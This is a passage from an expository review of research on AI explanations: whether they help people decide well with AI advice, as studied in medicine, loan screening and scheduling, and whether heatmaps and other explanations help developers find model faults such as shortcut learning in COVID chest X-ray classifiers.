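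The researchers then estimated how accurate students treated the AI as being, based on how far they changed their minds. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being the right choice, and the AI recommends it. If she treats the AI as 73% accurate, and as equally likely to pick any of the wrong drugs when it makes a mistake, she should move to about 82%. If she moves to 91% instead, she is treating it as about 85% accurate. By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong.

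Khanna and colleagues emphasise that 88.2% is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. But students who saw no explanation already treated right advice as if it came from an AI that was 83.9% accurate, so the explanations account for only 4.3 of those points. The evidence that the explanations impaired students' judgement is also mixed. They increased the size of students' revisions more for wrong advice than for right advice, but the gap in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice grew slightly, from 8.1 to 9.0 points.

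### The cost of checking

People may also accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. People can follow the AI without thinking, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer, and they weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain.

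Suppose someone earns $1 for each right answer, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following it blindly earns 80 cents on average. Checking earns the full dollar if it catches every error, so checking is worthwhile only when the effort feels like less than 20 cents. If solving an easy maze and checking the AI's explanation each feel like 10 cents of effort, the explanation makes no difference. If a hard maze feels like 60 cents of effort to solve alone but 10 cents to check with the explanation, people will check the AI's answer only if they have the explanation, and will otherwise follow it blindly. A reward of $4 would make even the hard maze worth solving alone, because avoiding the AI's errors would then be worth 80 cents.

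Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who looked for maze exits with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People were also less likely to follow wrong advice when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the mazes were hard.

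This could be why explanations didn't help in some of the earlier experiments. Reading the AI's argument about a passage, for example, takes roughly as much effort as answering the question yourself. But mazes are an unusually favourable test, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer can check the arithmetic behind a score, but can't check whether the applicant will repay in three years.

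### Making people think first

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Cognitive forcing functions do this by, for example, delaying the explanation or asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested them in 2021 and, according to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, found that they led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a forcing function improves accuracy only if people's rate of following wrong advice falls by more than four points for every one-point fall in their rate of following right advice.

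Participants also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so their ratings would again have been a poor guide to design.

The dermatology study tested a simple forcing function by varying whether participants judged the photograph before or after seeing the AI's output. Accuracy in the final round was about the same either way, for both lay people and physicians. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. They report that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, and that it increased the share of "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 points higher on average, which wasn't statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written rationales.

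The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, so each group had about 19 people. A difference of 19 percentage points is therefore only three or four physicians. Asking physicians for a diagnosis first takes little effort and may preserve their independent judgement, but this result is weak evidence that it does.

### What the reader already knows

Unlike a physician, a lay person may have no diagnosis of their own to compare with a rationale. To test whether training explained the difference between the groups, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the physicians were deferential, and people who knew more about skin disease were less likely to be. The measure of deference is imperfect because it also counts people who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong on their own.

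Knowledge doesn't always protect people. Khanna and colleagues separated cases in which the student's first choice was right from those in which it was wrong. This table shows the share of points on the correct drug after the advice:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
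| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who started with the right drug gained almost nothing when the AI agreed and lost 14.4 points when it didn't. Bad advice could do little harm to students who were already wrong, and the same was probably true of many physicians in the dermatology study. The other version of the paper reports nearly the same gain and loss but attributes both to students who were uncertain at the start, so it isn't clear which students were most at risk.

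Explanations can also improve people's judgement of their own knowledge. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices, and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, they could predict the outcome themselves or delegate to an AI, whose predictions they didn't see until the end. Beforehand, some studied SHAP charts showing how each feature generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples.

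Those who saw the charts became better at judging their own ability, delegated more often and chose better when to delegate. This happened mainly when the charts showed that the AI's approach differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. A loan officer might notice that the model gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, realise she has been neglecting this, and leave new clients to the model. The participants were professionals in the field or close to it, so the result is more relevant to workplaces than most experiments with lay people.

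### Explaining the model's uncertainty

If a rationale makes advice sound too certain, explaining the uncertainty instead might help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 crowdworkers, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict. Another saw reasons for its level of certainty, such as a conflict between two documents. A third saw only the verdict and a percentage. Everyone could click to read the two documents the AI had used, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

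Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whichever version they saw and whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI less also tended to rely more on the documents. These findings are mostly about what people found useful, so they don't show that explaining uncertainty led to better decisions.

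In a pilot, participants who had to say whether each claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. Showing the evidence may be better than explaining the AI's output when the evidence is short and easy to read. In many real settings, though, people have to follow links to find it. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which overreliance was lower when answers listed sources, although participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

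Khanna and colleagues tested a simpler way to express uncertainty. Half of their students saw a single recommended drug, and half saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered scores by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 points with the probabilities. The researchers conclude that showing probabilities makes explanations more harmful in these cases. But even with an explanation, students who saw probabilities put more points on the correct drug (11.6%) than those who saw one recommendation (7.3%). Explanations therefore reduced the benefit of showing probabilities but didn't eliminate it.

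### When people avoid the explanation

All these effects depend on people looking at the explanation. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment by Alex Chan, an economist at the school. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

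Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more eager than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might mention race or gender. In one version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared. This suggests that some people preferred not to know whether a profitable decision was also discriminatory.

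People also underestimated how useful an explanation would be. In a second experiment, the AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent the gap earning a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had grounds to discount the rating if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan took them through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7% instead.

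### Must an explanation let its reader verify the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's prediction is correct. Explanations often fail, in their view, because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. The maze studies fit this theory well, and so does the popularity of the documents in the fact-checking study. A SHAP chart for the refused applicant, by contrast, explains her score but doesn't show whether she would have repaid.

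Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute this claim, since information can improve decisions without confirming any particular answer. Suppose a loan officer sees equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants, and on her own is right about 70% of each group. The model is right about 85% of the salaried applicants and 60% of the self-employed, so if she always follows it, she is right 72.5% of the time. Then an explanation shows her that the model ignores business accounts, and she correctly infers that it is weak on the self-employed. She now follows it only for salaried applicants and uses her own judgement for the rest, which raises her accuracy to 77.5%. This is better than she or the model could do alone, even though she hasn't verified any of the recommendations.

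Taken literally, the theory that explanations help only through verification is too strong. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, explanations improved participants' decisions about whether to delegate to an AI, even though they made those decisions before seeing its predictions and so couldn't verify them. Learning where a model is weak could count as a form of verification, but if "verify" covers anything that changes the reader's estimate of whether the advice is right, the theory no longer rules out much.

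Verification still matters for catching individual mistakes. The officer in the example accepts the model's wrong recommendations on 15% of salaried applicants. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was the better policy. She over-relies on the model in each of those cases when graded by outcome, but not when graded by strategy, because the model is more accurate than she is for salaried applicants. To avoid those mistakes, she would need evidence she could check in each case, such as a payslip showing a different income from the one on file.

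## What pooled studies and workplace trials found

The experiments described so far had mixed results. Heatmaps raised accuracy on hotel reviews, highlighted words did not on beer reviews, and written arguments helped with law school questions in one study but not in another. A meta-analysis reduces the reliance on single results by averaging all the studies that meet the same criteria. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that covers 33 studies from 27 articles.

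Haag included only studies that measured how often people chose correctly between two options, gave different groups different kinds of support, and showed the explanation while people were deciding. Haag left out studies that tested understanding by asking people to predict the model's output.

### What a standardised difference measures

Two points of accuracy on mole photographs may not mean the same as two points on loan applications, so Haag converted every result to a common unit:

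standardised difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

Suppose loan officers who see only the model's recommendation get 70% of cases right on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. A standardised difference of 0.09 is then about one percentage point, and one of 0.52 is about six. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 would move an average officer to the 54th percentile of the group without explanations, and one of 0.52 would move her to the 70th.

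The unit has a weakness, because the standard deviation depends partly on how many cases each person judges. If every officer had a true accuracy of 70%, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 13 points on a 12-case test, but less than 7 points on a 48-case test. The same two-point gain would count as 0.15 on the short test and 0.30 on the long one.

Haag's main results are:

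| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution, against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples, against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, against AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

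The top row is weak evidence about explanations, since people in those studies also received the AI's prediction. The second row isolates the explanation's effect and is, in effect, an average behavioural value. It is small, and smaller still in studies with a low risk of bias. Haag rated this risk by checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or researchers dropping participants afterwards. The four high-risk studies had an average effect of 0.28, while the 17 low-risk ones had an average of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was no longer significant either.

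Explanations seem to have had a similar, small effect in most of these experiments and a quite different effect in a few. When Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, the average hardly changed (0.10), but the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Some drop was expected, because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike. Haag interprets the evidence differently, concluding that the effect depends heavily on the setting, since an average near zero could result from large gains in some settings and large losses in others.

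Some of the AI-alone groups saw only a prediction, and others also saw the AI's confidence. Adding an explanation may help less when people already see the AI's confidence, as in the beer-review experiment, so a designer who plans to show it should probably expect a smaller benefit than the average.

### Why the types are not interchangeable

Haag found no significant difference between attributions, examples and counterfactuals, but this does not show that they are equally effective. The interval for counterfactuals runs from a moderate loss to a gain about twice as large as the average for attributions. Only attributions had a significant effect by themselves, but this does not show that they work better, because their estimate is more precise and lies well inside the intervals for the other two.

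The comparison is also mostly between studies, so the task, the participants and the AI varied along with the type of explanation. If examples suit image tasks and attributions suit tables of numbers, pooling the tasks could make the two types look equally helpful. Haag explains the result with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information matches the mental work the task requires. On this theory, the same type of explanation can help with one task and hinder another.

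All the studies Haag pooled also had people classify cases, but the refused loan applicant has a different task. A counterfactual may not improve a loan officer's accuracy, yet it may be the only one of the three explanation types that shows the applicant how much debt to pay off. The three types did not include written rationales, so the averages are weak evidence about the explanations that chatbots give.

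### Explanations with and without feedback

People using an AI can do better than they would unaided and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compares human-AI combinations with whichever of the two was better alone, and calls an improvement over both "synergy". Synergy is harder to achieve than a positive behavioural value. The heatmap on the hotel reviews had a positive behavioural value, but people who saw it were much less accurate than the model alone, so synergy was strongly negative.

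The review covers 74 studies and 370 effect sizes, as one experiment can provide several comparisons. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not produce synergy, meaning better performance together than either achieved alone.

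Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed the same 74 studies and found that a typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, offered no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies gave feedback on outcomes in any condition.

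Synergy was negative when people had explanations but no feedback (−0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

There is a plausible reason for this pattern. Suppose a model keeps recommending approval because applicants have old accounts, and a loan officer later sees that many of those borrowers defaulted. She needs the outcomes to learn that something is wrong, and the explanations to learn that she should distrust recommendations based on account age.

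But the evidence cannot show that feedback caused the difference, because none of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, longer sessions or weaker AIs. A weaker AI would matter a great deal, because synergy is more likely when people are better than the AI. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results held. This makes those factors less likely as explanations but doesn't rule out unrecorded ones. The conditions with both explanations and feedback also supplied only 24 effect sizes, from at most ten studies.

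Berger and colleagues' claim in their abstract that explanations raise synergy "only when" people get feedback is therefore too strong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, written rationales didn't improve accuracy even with feedback after every case, which also counts against the simplest version of the claim.

Berger and colleagues emphasise whether people who have explanations get better results when they also get feedback. But a manager whose staff already get feedback needs to know whether adding explanations would help them.

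### Radiologists with step-by-step rationales

Most of the pooled experiments cannot show what happens when professionals use explanations in their own field. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists averaging nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases in free text from a short description and one or two scans, making 2,020 assessments in total.

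One group worked alone. The others received advice that GPT-4 had written in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Radiologists | Advice correct | Gain over no support, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
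| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The step-by-step group also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. This is one of the best results for written rationales among professionals. However, the short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes gave a brief reason, so the comparison is partly between a short explanation and a long one.

The larger problem is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, so it was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. If radiologists get a case right 90% of the time with correct advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice, one more correct recommendation in 20 adds 3 points to their average accuracy, which would be a large part of the 7.2 points.

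Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, with mixed results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the short-answer group. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the short-answer group 89.6%, which was not a significant difference. They point out that this second test discards the cases where the advice made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

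Other adjustments weaken the result further. With controls for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the paper reports a 7.0-point advantage over the short answer, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. But it prints the same estimate, interval and p-value for a second comparison, so one of the two is probably a mistake. With controls for the length of the advice, the length of the answers and the time taken, the advantage shrinks to 2.5 points. This last adjustment may remove part of the rationale's real benefit, because a rationale is longer than a short answer by design and may help by making radiologists think for longer.

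Spitzer and colleagues credit the gain to radiologists' ability to spot errors in the reasoning, but their data support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis as their own answer between 63% and 80% of the time when it came first on the list, and 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. The rate for wrong short answers was similar to the step-by-step rate, between 25.0% and 30.6%, so the long rationale did not help radiologists reject more bad advice than the short answer did.

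The step-by-step format differed most clearly from the short answer when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error. Radiologists followed 94.0% of those diagnoses with the step-by-step format and 81.2% with the short one. They reached the right answer, but probably not by checking the reasoning. These rates are rough because each format had such errors in only four or five cases, and the cases differed between formats.

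The rationale had a positive behavioural value, but synergy was negative because GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the four groups.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

In a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real submissions to a global health challenge. They made some decisions without AI support, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

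The researchers have published several versions of the study, and their conclusions have changed. An early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, focused on how closely screeners followed the AI. Screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave a rationale, but the rationale made no difference on objective criteria, which they could settle from the facts in the proposal. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were also more likely to overrule them, especially when the AI gave a rationale. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

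The 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found that across 3,002 decisions, both kinds of AI support improved decision quality over unaided screening, but adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version of the paper, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made screeners particularly likely to accept advice to reject proposals, including ones that an expert panel thought should advance.

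The researchers had earlier associated the rationales with scrutiny, but they now conclude that the rationales suppress "productive overrides", cases where a person rightly rejects the AI's advice. The clicking result was weaker evidence because nobody assigned screeners to click more, and people who already doubted a recommendation may have examined it more closely.

It is unclear how much the rationales raised agreement overall. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest version, reports 54% agreement with GPT-4 among people who never saw its advice and roughly 75% among those who saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale. If those figures are right, most of the rise came from the recommendation itself, and the harm from rationales came mainly from which recommendations people accepted. The versions agree that rationales made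 people more compliant on at least some decisions. Neither of the two versions that assess quality found that rationales improved on bare recommendations.

"Quality" here means agreement with a panel of experts (four, according to Okoone), not whether a venture succeeded. If a screener rejected a proposal that the panel liked, that counts as an error even if the venture would have failed. Wrongly rejecting a strong proposal usually ends its chances, while wrongly advancing a weak one takes up some of the next reviewers' time. A rationale that mainly increases rejections is therefore a poor fit for a first screening, though a fraud team might welcome the same effect.

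### Heatmaps for inspectors and advice for nurses

Heatmaps have done better than rationales in some professional work. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes experiments with factory inspectors looking for defective products and radiologists examining medical images. In both settings, people with heatmaps outperformed those with only the AI's output. The factory inspectors' median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps.

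The importance of a five-fold fall depends on the starting error rate. A fall from 25% to 5% prevents five times as many errors as a fall from 5% to 1%, although the ratio is the same. A median also describes only the middle inspector, so the worst inspectors may not have improved. Even a four-point reduction could be valuable in a factory that checks thousands of products a day, and it is probably larger than most of the effects in Haag's meta-analysis.

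*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. People planning hospital shifts received AI advice with or without explanations. The explanations did not significantly change how many recommendations people accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. People did welcome the explanations, and four of them connected explanations with more trust or more willingness to act on the advice.

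Eye tracking showed that planners who were given explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers conclude that planners read the explanation instead of checking the plan. The latest MIT Solve paper describes the same problem of persuasive text replacing independent verification. The nursing study measured acceptance, not whether the resulting schedules were better, so it can't show whether the change in attention did any harm.

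### What could explain the different results

The four studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Users | Explanation | What users could check it against | Result compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step rationale | The scan and case description | More accurate, but the advice was also better |
| Lane and colleagues | Expert and volunteer screeners | Written rationale | The proposal, for objective criteria only | No better |
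| *Explainable AI improves task performance* | Factory inspectors and radiologists | Heatmap | The marked part of the image or product | More accurate |
| *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* | Shift planners | Explanation of scheduling advice | The shift plan | No significant change in acceptance |

The trials give little support to the idea that expertise changes how explanations affect decisions, though experts should be better at noticing bad reasoning. At MIT Solve, the early analysis found the same effects on experts and volunteers. In the radiology study, short answers raised specialists' accuracy on cases from their own specialty by 7.9 points compared with no support, and step-by-step rationales raised it by 13.0. The difference of 5.1 points is no larger than the 7.2 for the whole group, so there is no sign that closer knowledge made the long rationale more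 useful. In the dermatology experiments, primary care physicians gained least from written rationales, though that difference could easily have been chance. Unlike the radiologists, they were working outside their specialty, which may matter, but no trial has varied this while keeping the task the same.

The accuracy of the advice probably explains part of the contrast between radiology and MIT Solve. At MIT Solve, screeners saw the same recommendation with or without a rationale, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the rationale. In the radiology trial, GPT-4's diagnoses were also more accurate in the step-by-step format. A hospital that chose this format would get the more accurate diagnoses along with any benefit from reading the reasoning, so it would not need to know which one helped. But the difference in accuracy makes the trial weaker evidence that reading a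 rationale helps. A hospital could also have GPT-4 reason step by step and show only its conclusion, which the trial did not test.

The results best fit the idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the AI's answer. A heatmap on a product shows an inspector where to look, and she can then see for herself whether there is a scratch. In the mazes, people could similarly trace the suggested route. But when a rationale calls a proposal insufficiently innovative, a screener has nothing like that to look at, and rationales increased compliance at MIT Solve on subjective criteria like this one. A heatmap over a photograph of a single mole marks something the viewer had already noticed, so she still has to work out whether it is cancer.

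The radiology results weaken this account. If radiologists had used the step-by-step reasoning to check the advice, they should have rejected more wrong diagnoses than the short-answer group did, but they didn't. The account was also proposed after the results were known, and the trials weren't designed to test it. A direct test would give the same people the same advice on two sets of cases, with a rationale they could check against the evidence in only one set.

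The role of feedback at work is also unclear. Inspectors may learn quickly that a product they passed was faulty, while screeners may never hear what became of a venture they rejected. Feedback and checkability therefore tend to occur together, and either could explain the heatmaps' success. A lender could separate their effects using old loans whose outcomes it already knows. It would randomly assign its officers to see the model's recommendations with or without explanations, then randomly choose half of each group to learn after every decision whether the borrower had repaid.

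## Explanations for finding and fixing faults in a model

A developer can repair a faulty model so that nobody has to catch the same mistake again, while a loan officer who distrusts the model can only overrule it one application at a time. Explanations are worth the developer's time if they lead her to faults or repairs that she would have missed, or found more slowly, by testing the model directly.

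### From a suspicious explanation to a repair

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network that also uses the branch where each person applied. A developer looks through the SHAP values of 50 refused applicants and sees that the North Street branch has a large negative share in most of them. From there she might proceed as follows:

1. She decides whether the explanation is suspicious. The SHAP values are some evidence that the branch lowers these applicants' scores. They aren't evidence of a fault, because people who apply at North Street may really default more often.
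2. She forms a hypothesis. A colleague remembers that North Street spent two years lending only to people who had missed payments elsewhere, so most of its loans in the training data ended in default. The explanation gave her a feature to ask about, but the reason came from the colleague.
3. She tests the hypothesis by changing the branch, and nothing else, on 1,000 applications and running the model again. If 200 refusals turn into approvals, the model relies on the branch. This takes access to the model but no explanation.
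4. She chooses a repair. She could remove the unusual loans, correct any outcomes that someone recorded wrongly, add ordinary loans from North Street, or constrain the model so that the branch can't affect its score. The SHAP values would look the same whichever repair was best.
5. She checks the retrained model on recent applications that weren't in the training data. A new SHAP chart in which the branch has no share isn't enough, since the model may now get the same pattern from applicants' postcodes.

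### The chest X-ray shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. A model that relies on a shortcut can look accurate until someone uses it on data where the feature and the right answer no longer occur together.

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way, with positive and negative images from separate sources, to find out what the models had learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore correlated perfectly with the diagnosis.

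A performance test showed a problem before anyone looked at an explanation. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so mismatched labels weren't the cause.

Heatmaps then suggested where to look. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but often highlighted the laterality markers (letters that distinguish the patient's left from right). They also highlighted the image edges and the diaphragm.

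To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Any alteration might affect the model's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. These figures come from one pair of images, but the effect is too large and specific to dismiss.

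The strongest argument for explanations in this case is that good results at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts in the models, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at hospitals they weren't trained on. If more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new one.

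DeGrave and colleagues recommended collecting positive and negative images in the same way, but they didn't carry out a repair. Repair may not be easy, because models trained on images from a single Spanish region also did badly on images from elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help. For instance, ten thousand more negative X-rays from the same American hospital would not remove the coincidence.

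The models probably did little harm. DeGrave told his computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use of them was likely "rare or nonexistent". His co-author Joseph Janizek added that a model can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many images. A developer who inspects five heatmaps could easily miss such a fault.

### Tests of explanations as fault detectors

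A heatmap that hardly depends on a model can't reveal the model's faults. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether heatmaps depend on the model. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Neither procedure leaves a network with useful information about the images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

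Plain slopes and GradCAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating slopes, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the network scrambled the signs of its attributions, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture and might have thought the heatmap sensible.

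Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for debugging, but passing is weak evidence that the method is useful, since a meaningless pattern would also pass if it changed with the model's parameters. The results also depend on the images used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the test that combined several objects in one image, and Guided Backpropagation passed that version.

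In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted specific faults. They placed every bird in a training set against sky and every dog against bamboo. When shown only the backgrounds, the resulting model predicted the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried put much of the weight on the background.

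The methods did worse with other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like that from a model trained with the right label (0.73 to 0.99 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1). A heatmap's appearance could also mislead when a model received the wrong kind of input. Given a picture of clothing, a clothing model and a model trained on handwritten digits produced similar-looking slope heatmaps (0.70), although their rankings of the pixels were unrelated.

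The same study had 54 people act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. With two of the three kinds of heatmap, their median rating for releasing the model was 4 out of 5 when it was sound and 2 when it relied on image backgrounds. With the third kind, the median was 3 in both cases. The testers rejected models with mislabelled training data or randomised parameters more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They would have to rely more on heatmaps in a task where they couldn't judge the predictions themselves.

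In both the bamboo test and the X-ray study, the people examining the heatmaps had some idea of what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where people don't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. They then added the planted feature to images from other classes to check whether a model had learned to rely on it. A model counted as faulty if this changed its answer to the class with the planted feature more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

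When the tag was present, heatmaps from both faulty and sound models highlighted it. For dog photographs, the researchers compared slope heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for faulty models and 0.76 for models that did not rely on the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from the heatmap whether her model was faulty. None of the attribution methods worked well on the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

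The researchers also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. These are the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
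| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images, such as "hospital tag". They were the only explanation that led people to reject a faulty model, and only after a warning. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for unknown shortcuts. However, unwarned people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one. That difference isn't enough to justify withdrawing a model, but it might be enough to make a developer test it further.

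*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. Even in the 2022 hand X-ray study, heatmaps for images without the tag differed noticeably between faulty and sound models under three of the four methods. But such differences may not help most developers, because a developer usually has only one model, and if she had a sound one to compare it with, she would use the sound one instead.

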